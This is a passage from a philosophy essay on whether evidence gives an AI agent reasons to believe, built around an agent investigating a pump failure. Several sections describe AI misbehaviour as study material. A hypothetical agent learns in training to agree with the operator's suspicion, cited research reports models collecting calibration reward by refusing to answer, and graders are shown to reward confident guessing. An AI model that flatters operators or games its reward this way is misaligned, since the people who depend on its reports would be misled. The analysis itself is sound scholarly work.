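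If we apply this reply to the "only if" norm, we get Prohibition and Permission but not Favouring. The count of 412 shows that believing the number is odd would violate the norm, so the agent shouldn't believe that. It also shows that believing Q would not violate the norm, but that only makes the belief permissible. Likewise, the leak alarm and the backup sensor make it permissible under this norm to believe P, but the norm doesn't make it better to believe P than to have no view. Any positive reason to believe P must come from somewhere else, such as the factory's need to know.

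Replacing the truth norm with a knowledge norm wouldn't help. Timothy Williamson and others hold that one should believe something only if one knows it. This norm is stricter, because an agent that believed P and was right by luck would violate it, but an agent with no beliefs would still comply.

The "if and only if" norm does require true beliefs, so it could support a reason to believe both P and Q. But it requires too many of them. The agent would violate it once for every trivial truth about its log that it didn't believe. Some truths are also impossible to believe. Suppose it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining. That whole claim is true, but it would become false as soon as someone believed it. Requiring people to believe it would conflict with the widely held principle that we can't be obliged to do the impossible.

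One way to keep a positive norm is to limit it to questions that someone is considering, as one version of Ichikawa's norm does. Hanson (2024), in *How and When to be a Constitutivist*, gives a similar sample norm, which says that if you are wondering whether something is true and then get overwhelming evidence that it is, you should believe it. Hanson also gives a sample negative norm without this limit, which says that you should not believe something when you have overwhelming evidence that it is false.

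A norm limited to questions the agent is wondering about is much more plausible, but it leaves unexplained why wondering makes the difference. The best explanation may be that the norm governs inquiry rather than belief. Someone who tries to find out which part failed, gets overwhelming evidence, and forms no view has inquired badly. But the goal of an inquiry is to answer its question, so an agent that has taken up the question about the pump already has something very like an aim. On this explanation, the norm doesn't show that evidence can give a reason without an aim.

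Other philosophers avoid talk of what we ought to believe and say only that it is good, in some sense, for a belief to be true. A belief in Q would then be a good belief, but it doesn't follow that the agent has a reason to form it. Similarly, a sharp knife is a good knife, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to make more knives.

### Whether the nature of belief can give a norm authority

Even if belief came with a suitable norm, we could ask Korsgaard's question about it. Epistemic constitutivists hold that epistemic norms apply to us because of what believing or inquiring is. *How to be an Epistemic Constitutivist* (2025) illustrates the idea with building a house. Part of what it is to build a house is that you should try to make it stable, and someone who denied this wouldn't understand what building a house is. But a person could still ask why they should build a house.

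Horst's *In Defense of Constitutivism About Epistemic Normativity* states the general objection that standards of correctness that are part of an activity are never enough to generate normative reasons. Horst thinks constitutivists can answer it. David Enoch has pressed the objection for action. If acting has a constitutive aim, someone could still be content to do things that are just like actions but lack this aim, and it is unclear what reason they would have to perform real actions instead.

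For belief, this imagined case is close to a real one. For example, a system that behaves in the right way has Schwitzgebel's belief\*, whether or not any truth norm applies to it. Suppose two agents read the same pump records and reach the same conclusions in the same way, but only one has states subject to the norm. According to the constitutivist, the leak alarm gives a reason only to that agent. It is hard to see why this difference should matter if the operator could choose between them. A constitutivist can reply that people can't choose to stop having beliefs, so they can't escape the norm. That is true of people, but being unable to escape a norm doesn't by itself give the norm any authority. And developers presumably have some choice about what kind of states their systems have.

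*A practice-based account of the truth norm of belief* argues that the truth norm is binding because it belongs to a justified social practice, one that helps people to produce and preserve knowledge and to cooperate. This is a better answer to Korsgaard's question, but as in Hannon and Woodard's account, the norm's authority depends on what the practice does for people. For the norm to bind an AI system, the system would presumably have to take part in the practice, for example by giving testimony that others rely on. The pump agent takes part when it reports P, but not by having no view about Q.

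In *The Unruly Mind*, Schnurr (2017) rejects the idea that a norm is part of what belief is. She finds it more natural to think that belief is like boiling than like being offside in football. A liquid boils entirely because of its physical condition, whereas a footballer is offside partly because of the rules about where players may stand. She doesn't reject norms of belief, but she wants them to be strong enough to impose genuine obligations that nobody can opt out of, and she argues that the nature of the mind can't supply such norms.

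In *Aiming at Truth*, Glüer and Wikforss similarly argue that belief aims at truth only in the sense that it plays a distinctive role. Evidence tends to produce and change beliefs, and beliefs provide reasons for further beliefs and for actions. They object to Velleman that if what matters is how the regulating mechanism is designed, a state could count as a belief while having almost no connection with evidence. Velleman would reply that some beliefs are like this. Glüer and Wikforss think we can account for such beliefs by considering everything beliefs do, including their part in theoretical reasoning, which they say other accounts have neglected.

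On this minimal reading, "belief aims at truth" describes beliefs without giving anyone a reason to have them. The agent's state about the seal would play much of the role of a belief if it formed in response to the log and led the agent to infer that the bearing wasn't the first part to fail and to recommend a new seal. The agent could have such a state without having the concept of belief, which it would need to deliberate in the way Shah describes. We also wouldn't have to show that its mechanisms were designed to track the truth, as Velleman requires. But the agent's states playing this role would not be enough for its evidence to give it a reason to believe either P or Q.

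### Support without a demand

Many philosophers assume that reasons for belief are normative in the way that reasons for action are. In *Reasons for Belief and Normativity*, Glüer and Wikforss argue that this assumption lacks support. The normativity in question is a genuine "ought" that comes from the reasons themselves and doesn't depend on an aim. Philosophers usually introduce it by contrasting normative and motivating reasons for action.

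The contrast is harder to draw for belief. If a knock on the head makes you believe that there is beer in the fridge, the knock explains your belief but isn't your reason for it in any sense. To explain a belief by giving the believer's reason, we have to cite something that, if true, would support the belief at least a little. Glüer and Wikforss discuss someone who believes that vaccines cause autism because a child developed behavioural problems soon after a vaccination. The belief is irrational, but the sequence of events is still evidence of a causal connection, though extremely weak, which is why we can recognise it as the person's reason. So the same relation of support seems to be involved whether we are explaining a belief or justifying it.

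If Glüer and Wikforss are right, we can say that the leak alarm supports P and the count supports Q, and even call these reasons, without implying that the agent ought to believe anything. This fits what we have said about evidence so far, since likelihood ratios measure support without implying any obligation. Glüer and Wikforss claim only that nobody has given a compelling argument that reasons for belief are normative, which doesn't prove that they aren't. But someone like Kelly still has to show what the reason to believe Q adds to the fact that the evidence supports Q.

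Oliveira reaches a more definite conclusion in *Evading the Doxastic Puzzle by Deflating Epistemic Normativity*. He begins with a puzzle based on work by William Alston. It seems that we sometimes ought to believe things, that we ought to do only what we can control, and that we can't control our beliefs. These can't all be true if "ought" means the same thing throughout, and Oliveira suggests that it doesn't. When we say that a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour, we are comparing it with a standard we accept for clocks, without implying that it has an obligation or any control. When we say that wealthy Americans ought to donate to Oxfam, we typically mean that they are required to. Oliveira thinks that when we say what someone ought to believe, we are always ranking an attitude by some epistemic standard, as with the clock, so it doesn't matter that we can't control our beliefs.

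He then argues that this solution leaves us with no normative reasons for belief at all:

1. If the solution is right, nobody is ever required to have a particular attitude toward a proposition.
2. Whenever someone has decisive reasons for something, it is required of them. So nobody ever has decisive reasons to have a particular attitude.
3. If people had reasons for attitudes, those reasons would sometimes be decisive.
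4. So nobody has any normative reasons for belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment.

Oliveira accepts this conclusion. He suggests that by "epistemic reasons" we may mean only reasons relative to a domain, or simply evidence.

Q shows a weakness in step 3. Oliveira supports that step by saying that if we have decisive reasons neither to believe something nor to disbelieve it, we have decisive reasons to suspend judgment. That would follow if we had to take one of the three attitudes. But an agent that has never considered Q has taken none of them, and it may not need to. Its evidence could then favour believing Q, as Favouring allows, without ever giving it decisive reasons to believe Q rather than have no attitude. One could also resist step 2 by saying that an agent is required to believe something only if it has control over its beliefs as well as decisive reasons. An agent without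 that control might then have decisive reasons to believe P without being required to.

Oliveira's account is easy to apply to an AI system. A clock can fall short of a standard, so a language model can too, even if it has no control over its states and perhaps even if they are only quasi-beliefs. We can say that the agent ought to believe P in the sense that believing P ranks well by a standard we accept for agents that investigate breakdowns. Whether we say the same about Q depends on the standard we adopt. A standard that compares only belief, disbelief and suspension of judgment ranks believing Q highest, but doesn't rank it against having no attitude. The factory could also adopt a standard that counts forming useless beliefs as a fault.

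### The rules of the game

Maguire and Woods accept that evidence gives normative reasons, but deny that these reasons are authoritative. An authoritative reason helps to explain what someone "just plain ought" to do, given all the standards that apply to them. They think only practical reasons do this, while epistemic reasons explain which belief is correct, much as facts about a chess position explain which move is correct.

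In their example, you are playing chess with a friend, and someone threatens to punch you if you move your knight to a certain square. The chess program Stockfish can score the move, but its score doesn't account for the punch. You have to work out how good the move is and how much winning matters. You might take the punch in a world championship, but you wouldn't in a friendly game. They also imagine a game in which every move you make kills people, better moves kill more, and stopping kills even more. The best moves are still the best by the standards of chess, but you have no authoritative reason to make them.

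Maguire and Woods argue that belief works the same way. Suppose you have to cut one of two wires, and your evidence strongly suggests that cutting the green one will blow up the building. Someone offers you fifty dollars not to believe this. The money can't be weighed directly against the evidence, because they aren't on the same scale. But you have a very strong practical reason to have a correct belief about the green wire. Your evidence makes it correct to believe that cutting it will blow up the building, so your practical reason becomes a reason to believe that, and it easily outweighs the fifty dollars.

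This differs from Steglich-Petersen and Skipper's account, on which the original records gave the agent some reason to believe P and a weaker reason to believe its negation. On Maguire and Woods's account, the epistemic reasons must first determine which attitude is correct. If the original records made it correct to suspend judgment, the factory's need for a correct view gave the agent a practical reason to suspend judgment and none to believe P. Once the backup sensor's readings made it correct to believe P, the same need became a reason to believe it.

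The account also explains why it seemed odd that the agent should have a better reason to believe Q than to believe P. It has a better epistemic reason to believe Q, because its evidence is conclusive. But it has no authoritative reason to believe Q, because nobody has a practical reason to want a correct belief about the number of entries. Maguire and Woods give the similar example of how many times the letter "e" appears in a paragraph of their paper. They say that when a belief would only take up space, we ought to have no attitude on the matter, even if one attitude would be correct. They leave open whether there is always a slight practical reason to believe correctly. If there is, an agent with nothing else to do until morning might have a weak reason to believe Q.

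Their view is harder to accept when an agent forms a false belief about Q. If the agent knows that there are 412 entries and believes that the number is odd, Maguire and Woods can say that its belief is epistemically worse than a belief in Q. But if nothing practical depends on the matter, they have to say that it has no more authoritative reason to hold one belief than the other. Some people will find this unacceptable. *Why Belief is No Game* (2021), a reply to their paper, rejects the whole picture as misguided. Believing certainly differs from playing chess, since a chess player can deliberately make a bad move to cheer up a friend, while nobody can deliberately believe that 412 is odd. But this difference concerns how far we control our beliefs, and it doesn't show that the evidence about 412 has an authority that the position on a chessboard lacks.

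On this account, an AI system can have authoritative reasons only if it is the kind of thing that has practical reasons of its own. Maguire and Woods don't say whether practical reasons come from desires, duties or the value of what an action brings about, so they leave open what an AI system would need to have them. Stockfish can calculate that moving the knight is the best move, but hardly anyone thinks it has a reason to win. If the pump agent also lacks practical reasons, its evidence can still make P the correct thing for it to believe, but only the people who need to know about the pump have an authoritative reason to care whether it gets this right.

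## Can an aim set by training supply the reason?

If evidence gives a reason only in combination with an aim, the pump agent has a reason of its own to believe that the seal failed first (P) only if some suitable aim is its own. It is natural to look for that aim in training, which shaped almost everything the agent does. But people use "the system's aim" for at least four things:

- the training objective, such as low prediction error or high reward
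- the goal the trained system pursues, which is whatever its behaviour now tends to bring about in varied circumstances
- the task a user gives it, in this case finding out why the pump failed
- the purpose its developer states, such as giving operators reports they can rely on

We can add details to the pump case so that these lead to different verdicts on P. Suppose that in fine-tuning, the developer gave the agent one point for naming the part that failed first and nothing for any other reply. The operators in the practice cases nearly always suspected the right part, so the agent developed a habit of working out what the operator suspects and agreeing. The present operator suspects the bearing. The developer has also announced that the agent will name a cause only when it is at least 75% sure. On the original records, the probability of P was about 0.67.

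The agent's best reply under the training objective is "the seal", because that answer is more likely to be right and a wrong one isn't penalised. The goal the agent actually pursues favours blaming the bearing. The developer's stated purpose favours saying that the cause is still uncertain. Only the operator's task requires a true belief about the pump. On Steglich-Petersen and Skipper's account, anyone who needs such a belief thereby has a reason to believe P, and a weaker reason to believe that P is false.

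Completing the task is the kind of aim an instrumentalist needs, but so far only the operator has it. The agent would have it too, at least until it finished the job, if training had produced an agent that adopts its users' tasks as goals. In this version of the case, training did not produce such an agent.

### Goals that come from reward

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that only some kinds of training give a system goals of its own. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty, and learns to eat them whenever it sees them. Learning has connected a state of the bird's visual system to pecking, partly because that state tends to occur when red pellets are present. According to Dretske, this makes eating the pellets an action of the bird's.

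Butlin thinks this theory is too broad, because an image classifier also satisfies it. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to label pictures by comparing its answers with the correct labels. It presumably developed a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas and causes it to answer "panda". AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood, but neither seems to pursue a goal.

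In the supervised learning that trained AlexNet, the feedback specified the correct output each time, and the network's answer didn't affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a score, and what the system does affects what it faces next. To do well, it has to learn to do things that score nothing now but lead to situations where it can score more. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and he thinks a system is an agent if and only if its outputs result from learning that has this sensitivity.

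His main example is a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. For each situation s and action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow. After each step, it moves that estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose we trained a pump agent this way, with all estimates starting at 0, γ at 0.9, and each update changing an estimate by half the error. Opening the backup sensor's file earns nothing, but naming the seal afterwards earns 1. On the first attempt, the estimate for naming the seal after reading the file rises to 0.5. On the second attempt, the error for opening the file is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to about 0.23. The agent now tends to open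 the file because doing so leads to a later reward.

Explanations like this, Butlin says, are about the whole system, since it is the whole system that deals with its surroundings over a series of steps. That is why he thinks reinforcement learning gives rise to goals, whereas supervised learning gives the parts of a system functions and nothing more. (He doesn't claim that such a system has a goal in mind, as a person might.)

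By this test, a language model that has only been through pre-training is not an agent. During training, its predictions did not affect the text it read next, so it could not learn to exploit such effects. In use, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but only after training has ended. The pump agent has a better claim to being an agent if its developer scored entire investigations, in which opening one file changed what the agent read next.

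The case is less clear if the developer only scored single replies. Each word of a reply affects the next, so the system could have learned to write early words for the sake of later ones. But we could treat the reply as one output, as Butlin does with translation programs that compare complete sentences before producing any. Training would then resemble a bandit problem, in which a system learns which of several levers gives the highest reward, and its choice affects nothing else. Butlin doesn't think that solving such problems generally makes a system an agent.

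On Butlin's view, the pump agent doesn't stop being an agent when training ends and its weights stay fixed, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. A drawback of this focus on history is that two systems could behave identically and only one of them have goals. If the developer had instead trained the agent to copy each step in transcripts of expert investigations, it might open the same files in the same order and reach the same conclusions, but Butlin would say that it had no goals. He similarly accepts that a perfect copy of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not at first be an agent.

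The training history also leaves the agent's goal unclear. Butlin explains a reinforcement learner's outputs by their contribution to reward. In our training story, naming the right part and agreeing with the operator earned almost the same reward, so the history alone fits an agent that seeks the truth about pumps, one that seeks agreement, and one that seeks points. These agents may differ only when the operator is wrong, so we would have to watch what the agent does in those cases to find out which one we have.

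### Degrees of agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung follows Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a goal in a minimal sense if ascribing the goal helps us to predict, understand or control its behaviour. Bacteria have goals in this sense because they reliably avoid harmful substances, while pocket calculators have none because they don't keep seeking out any particular state. Dung thinks that even a sufficiently complex pre-trained language model has the minimal goal of predicting text accurately, whereas Butlin denies that such models are agents.

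We can then easily show that the pump agent has goals, but it is less clear that this matters. Few people would say that a bacterium's goals give it a reason to believe anything. So we need to know how much agency a system needs before its goals can give it reasons. Dung doesn't ask this question, but his account helps with it because he treats agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality.

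Some of these seem irrelevant to belief. The pump agent lacks efficacy if a technician has to act on its reports, and gains some if it can shut the pump down. Dung points out that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, also have little efficacy, yet they surely have as much reason as anyone else to believe what their evidence supports. The pump agent's autonomy is limited in one respect if it does nothing until someone sends it a message, but an engineer who never investigated anything without being asked could still have reasons to believe what she found.

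Goal-directedness is more relevant. Beyond the minimal sense, Dung distinguishes goal-directed control from habit. A system with goal-directed control works out what to do by representing how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them. A system acting from habit has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists can tell the two apart in animals by making an outcome worthless and seeing whether the animal still works for it. We could tell the pump agent that the factory has scrapped the pump and that nobody there needs to know why it failed anymore. If the agent stopped comparing the alarms, that would suggest it had been comparing them to find out why the pump failed. If it continued, it might have been comparing them mostly out of habit.

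In other work, Butlin argues that systems that choose actions with a model of their environment act for reasons, because they represent facts that favour an action given their goals. Dung thinks that choosing actions this way shows only goal-directed control. Many philosophers think acting for reasons requires more, and Dung proposes that it is enough to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons as reasons, endorsing or rejecting them. He leaves open whether less would be enough. If not, the pump agent would need to be able to consider whether the factory's problem is a good reason to study the log, and to change what it was doing if it decided it wasn't.

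### Whose goals they are

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, agrees that AI systems can pursue goals, but argues that the goals belong to the people who design and approve the systems, and that the systems set only sub-goals. She contrasts them with animals, to which we can attribute goals of survival and reproduction. Popa says that even if researchers made an artificial life form that reproduced, its reproduction would serve the research project, perhaps because breeding new generations was cheaper than building them. On this view, the pump agent may set itself the sub-goal of finding a backup sensor, but the goal of learning why the pump failed is the factory's. The factory then has a reason to want an agent that believes P, but the agent has no reason of its own.

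One of Popa's examples shows that a designer's goal doesn't always favour accuracy. A program that monitors people's mental health overestimates the user's risk of self-harm when its information is unclear. This makes sense if its designers want to encourage people to seek help. But if the program's estimate is a belief, their goal favours a belief that the evidence doesn't support. (The designers could get the same caution by keeping the estimate accurate and having the program recommend help at a lower level of risk.) So even if a developer's purposes gave a system reasons for belief, those reasons would be epistemic only if the aim was a true belief about the matter in question.

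Popa mainly wants us to hold people responsible for the harm an AI system does, by tracing it back to those who set the system's goals and approved its use, rather than conclude that nobody is responsible because the system taught itself. That seems right, but it doesn't require the goals to belong only to those people. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd sheep for the farmers' benefit, but a sheepdog that herds other animals on its own, without benefiting the farmer, is still doing what it wants.

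The agent that agrees with operators is also a problem for her view, because nobody intended it to agree with them. Popa treats similar cases as failures to serve human goals. She discusses a robot toy that learns to run around the apartment and injures the child it was meant to entertain, and says its designers should have considered safety. The pump agent's developer should likewise correct its training. But until then, we can predict what the agent will say about P only by ascribing to it a goal that no human gave it.

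### What the scoring rewards

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a gap between what developers want and what they reward. Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because the usual tests reward guessing.

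Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 points for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is q if it answers and 0 if it doesn't, so answering is better whenever q is above 0. On the original pump records, "the seal" has an expected score of about 0.67, but answering would still be better if q were 0.01. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model on this test that answers "I don't know" when its best answer is uncertain. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

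They propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is above t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with confidence 0.6 can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should say it doesn't know. On the original records, the pump agent has a probability of two thirds, so it can expect about −0.33 points and should also decline to answer. The laboratory result raised that probability to 0.95, so with it the agent can expect 0.8 points and should answer.

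Training a model this way turned out to be hard. Wu and colleagues trained one with thresholds that varied from question to question, but its error rate hardly changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training method, which samples several answers to a question and compares their rewards. The method subtracts the average reward and then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose two of four answers are right and two are wrong. With a threshold of 0.75, the rewards are 1, 1, −3 and −3, which the method turns into 1, 1, −1 and −1. With a threshold of 0.9, the wrong answers get −9, but the method again produces 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect on the weights.

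He and colleagues left out the division and scaled the rewards so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate training. As they raised the threshold in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions a small model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy is below the 90% threshold, but the model clearly responded to the change. An operator could tell a pump agent trained this way how sure to be before answering, so the user's request would affect which answers it gave.

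Pre-training uses a different score, prediction error, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match how often each token occurs. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model systematically gave too much or too little probability to its more likely outputs, a simple rescaling would lower its error, so training should remove the mismatch. They report that pre-trained models are often well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match frequencies, and that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse, as it did for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions.

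But a model that is calibrated about text can still say false things. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to make up at least 20% of birthdays. The model's probabilities also match what people write, whether or not it is true, as with the maintenance reports whose writers habitually blame bearings.

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, but this can go wrong too. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that some models learned to collect this reward by declining to answer. Declining counted as a wrong answer in those experiments, so a model that said "I don't know" and gave itself no chance of being right had stated its confidence perfectly. The pump agent might earn more under such a scheme by refusing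 to name a part than by saying "the seal" with an honest confidence of 0.67. Models did not exploit the reward this way under a scheme designed so that deliberately answering wrongly would never increase a model's reward.

### Answers and beliefs

All these scores depend on a model's output. A student who guesses in an exam gives an answer without believing it, and the pump agent could likewise say "the seal" without believing P. With 1 point for a right answer and no penalty for a wrong one, the agent only needs to know which part is more likely to have failed first, so a probability of 0.51 and one of 0.99 lead to the same reply. When the threshold varies, it also needs to know roughly how likely its answer is to be right. Training with varying thresholds may therefore favour internal states that track the strength of the evidence, which would help make those states more like beliefs or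 credences. Even then, wherever the answer key is wrong, an agent that tracks it will outscore one that tracks the truth.

The student wants the marks, perhaps to get into university, and so has a reason to answer well. But nobody is scoring the pump agent by the time it reads the factory's log. The training objective explains why the agent does what it does, but the agent can no longer do well or badly at it. Training could give the agent a reason only by leaving it with a goal, and that goal may differ from the one the developer hoped for.

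Developers acknowledge that their training and testing can work against their stated purposes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that the company is trying to make its systems more reliable, but that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that both next-word prediction and tests of accuracy encourage unwarranted guesses.

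Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the two companies want their models to behave, which includes being honest and conveying how uncertain they are. These requests come closer to what an epistemic reason needs than a score for right answers does, because a model can convey its uncertainty honestly only if it has something like a degree of confidence. But they mostly concern what a model tells people, so a model with no view about which part failed could comply perfectly as long as it said so. And such a request gives a model an aim only if training, or an instruction in the model's input, gets the model to act on it.

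### An aim nobody chose

Suppose training does leave an agent with a goal of its own. We can test whether that goal gives the agent a reason by considering the proposition that the log has an even number of entries (Q). Suppose a bug in the developer's scoring program gave extra points whenever an agent worked out whether a file had an even number of entries. The trained agent now checks this in every file it opens, and counts again if its count disagrees with the index. When it finds that the log has 412 entries, does it have a reason to believe Q that the original agent lacked?

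An aim set by training can't be ruled out as a source of reasons just because the agent didn't choose it. People don't choose many of their aims either. Nobody decides to be curious, and children want to know what is inside a box before they can say why. If someone's curiosity about dinosaurs gives them a reason to believe what the fossils show, it can't matter that evolution and upbringing made them curious. An instrumentalist who counted only chosen aims would also face a regress. We choose an aim for a reason, that reason would depend on another chosen aim, and so on. If reasons come from aims at all, some of those aims must be unchosen.

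It doesn't follow that every unchosen aim gives a reason. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and sees nothing good about radios being on. Quinn thought this disposition explains why the man turns on radios but gives him no reason to do so. The agent that checks for even numbers looks very much like this man. It reliably pursues its goal and overcomes obstacles, but it can't point to anything good about the goal.

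Someone who thinks that desires give reasons could reply that the radio man doesn't have a desire, because a desire involves more than being disposed to act. People who want something usually find it attractive, are pleased when they get it, and are frustrated when they don't. Curiosity is like this, since not knowing can be quite unpleasant. This reply might save the reasons that come from human curiosity, but it makes it harder to show that the agent's goal gives it reasons. We would have to show that the goal comes with something like pleasure or frustration, and neither Butlin's account nor Dung's minimal sense of a goal requires either.

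Kolodny's principle about means and ends raises the same doubt. It says that a *reason* to pursue an aim carries over to the means, so it gives no reason to an agent that merely has the aim. An agent with the aim can still be incoherent if it ignores its count of 412, but it could fix this by believing Q or by dropping the aim, and we have so far given no grounds for favouring either.

Enoch's objection to constitutivism supports this. He argues that even if we can't escape the aims that come with being agents, we may still have no reason to pursue them. The case for aims that come from training is even weaker, because the agent's developer can remove them.

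If aims alone gave reasons, the developer could create and destroy reasons for belief by adjusting weights. Parents do something similar when they raise a child to love music and so give the child a reason to go to concerts, so the idea may be less absurd than it sounds. The difference seems to be that concerts are worth going to. If the parents had raised the child to love checking whether files have an even number of entries, we would be less sure that they had given the child any reason to do it beyond the enjoyment it would presumably bring.

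### Implanted aims and autonomy

Philosophers of autonomy have discussed aims that someone else puts into us. In an example of Alfred Mele's, Ann is an extremely hard-working philosopher and her colleague Beth is not. Their dean hires brainwashers, who give Beth, without her knowledge, values like Ann's. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous when she works all weekend and that Beth isn't, although they now have the same values. Harry Frankfurt holds that a person's autonomy depends on whether she identifies with her desires, however she came to have them. David Zimmerman, in the title of a paper, describes the dispute as one over personal history and psychological structure.

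Training looks rather like what the brainwashers did, since it changes what an agent pursues without giving the agent any say. But Beth already had values, and the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess the new ones in the light of the old. A pre-trained language model that isn't yet an agent has no values to override. Its first fine-tuning is therefore more like bringing up a child than like brainwashing an adult. The comparison with Beth fits better if a developer takes an agent that already cares about accuracy and retrains it to agree with operators. (Butlin's view has a curious consequence here. The agent's history of training is what gives it goals at all, and on a view like Mele's, that same history might be what prevents it from pursuing them autonomously.)

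A lack of autonomy doesn't settle whether Beth has reasons. Even if we deny that she is autonomous, we may think that her new values give her a reason to finish her paper, or that she had one all along because the paper is good. Her history most directly affects whether she deserves credit for working so hard. Similarly, the pump agent's aims might give it reasons even if they aren't autonomous. But endorsing its aims might not be enough to give it reasons, since the agent with the bug could endorse checking for even numbers if training had also rewarded that endorsement.

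### Ends worth having

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, criticise the idea that a machine is intelligent if it finds efficient means to whatever ends people specify. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the standard model, and compares its main problem to that of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell proposes that a machine should instead pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain what they are, so that it has an incentive to ask. A pump agent of this kind would find out whether the operator wants to know what failed or just to have support for a hunch.

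If the operator wanted support for a hunch, though, the agent would have no reason to tell the truth, or perhaps even to find it out. Wright and Sparks object that what people want is sometimes not worth doing. They think a machine should be able to assess ends for itself and respond to reasons for adopting them, and that a machine that pursued pointless ends with great skill wouldn't really be intelligent. One could dispute their use of "intelligent", since skill at pointless tasks can take a good deal of intelligence. But even if the agent that checks for even numbers is intelligent, there is no good reason for it to do that task.

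Wright and Sparks don't claim that machines have, or ever will have, the kind of freedom that Kant thought autonomy requires. But if training produced an agent that could assess ends as they recommend, it might notice that the factory is about to order new seals for two hundred pumps, conclude that it is worth finding out what failed, and read the log for that reason. It would see no reason to find out whether the number of entries is even. Its reason to believe P would then come from the factory's need. Training would have given it the ability to recognise that reason, much as a good upbringing helps people to recognise reasons that already existed.

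This still assumes that the factory's need can be a reason for the agent. An engineer in the same position has a contract, a salary and an ordinary moral duty not to let people down. The agent has no contract or salary, so other people's need for something it can provide would have to be reason enough. Moral philosophers who think anyone's needs give a reason to whoever can help could accept this, if the agent can have reasons at all. Those who think a person's reasons depend on what that person cares about would have to ask again whether the agent cares about the factory or only behaves as if it did.

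## How to test whether the system believes because of its evidence

Even if the factory's need gives the pump agent a reason to believe that the seal failed first (P), the agent may believe P because of something else. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes two students with equally strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes this because of the evidence, while Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. If we know only that the agent has read the leak alarm and now believes P, we can't tell whether it believes P because of the alarm, as Anna would, or for some other reason, as Barry would.

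### When a belief rests on a reason

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers most often analyse basing in terms of causes. A belief rests on a reason if the reason produces or sustains the belief in the right way. The condition "in the right way" is needed because of cases like one from Alvin Plantinga, in which someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea and scalds a leg. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief that the leg hurts, but it isn't a reason for that belief. Similarly, if the pump agent blamed whichever part its input mentioned most often, the leak alarm would cause it to believe P, but so would a line reporting that the seal was fine.

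Kevin McCain tries to exclude such cases by asking what would happen if we intervened. On his account, a belief rests on a set of reasons if each one directly causes the belief and together they would sustain it if all its other direct causes were removed. A reason is a direct cause if changing it, while holding everything else relevant fixed, would change the belief. Seeing Sylvia affects the belief about the leg only through the spilt tea, so it isn't a direct cause. This account suits AI systems well because a developer can return an agent to exactly the same state, delete one line of its input, and run it again, whereas we can't hold the rest of a person's mind fixed while we remove one reason.

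McCain's account handles chains of reasoning awkwardly. Suppose the agent infers from the alarm that the seal was leaking at 02:10, and then infers P from the leak. On this account, the belief in P doesn't rest on the alarm, because the alarm didn't cause it directly, although McCain can say that the belief depends on the alarm. Deleting the alarm from the input reveals this looser dependence, which is usually enough for an assessor who wants to know whether the agent's conclusions follow the records.

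John Turri holds that a reason has to cause a belief in a way that manifests one of the believer's cognitive traits, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain pattern. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of work on believing for reasons, borrows his example of a neural malfunction that makes Wilt's belief about some wilted lettuce sustain his belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. No habit of reasoning connects the two, so on Turri's account the lettuce belief isn't Wilt's reason. If Turri is right, we can't learn much from a single run of the pump agent. We need to see whether it reasons the same way when the records concern a valve and a gasket. *Epistemic Reasons II* objects that someone might have a settled disposition to move from one thought to another while believing that the first has no bearing on the second, and then the first hardly seems to be their reason.

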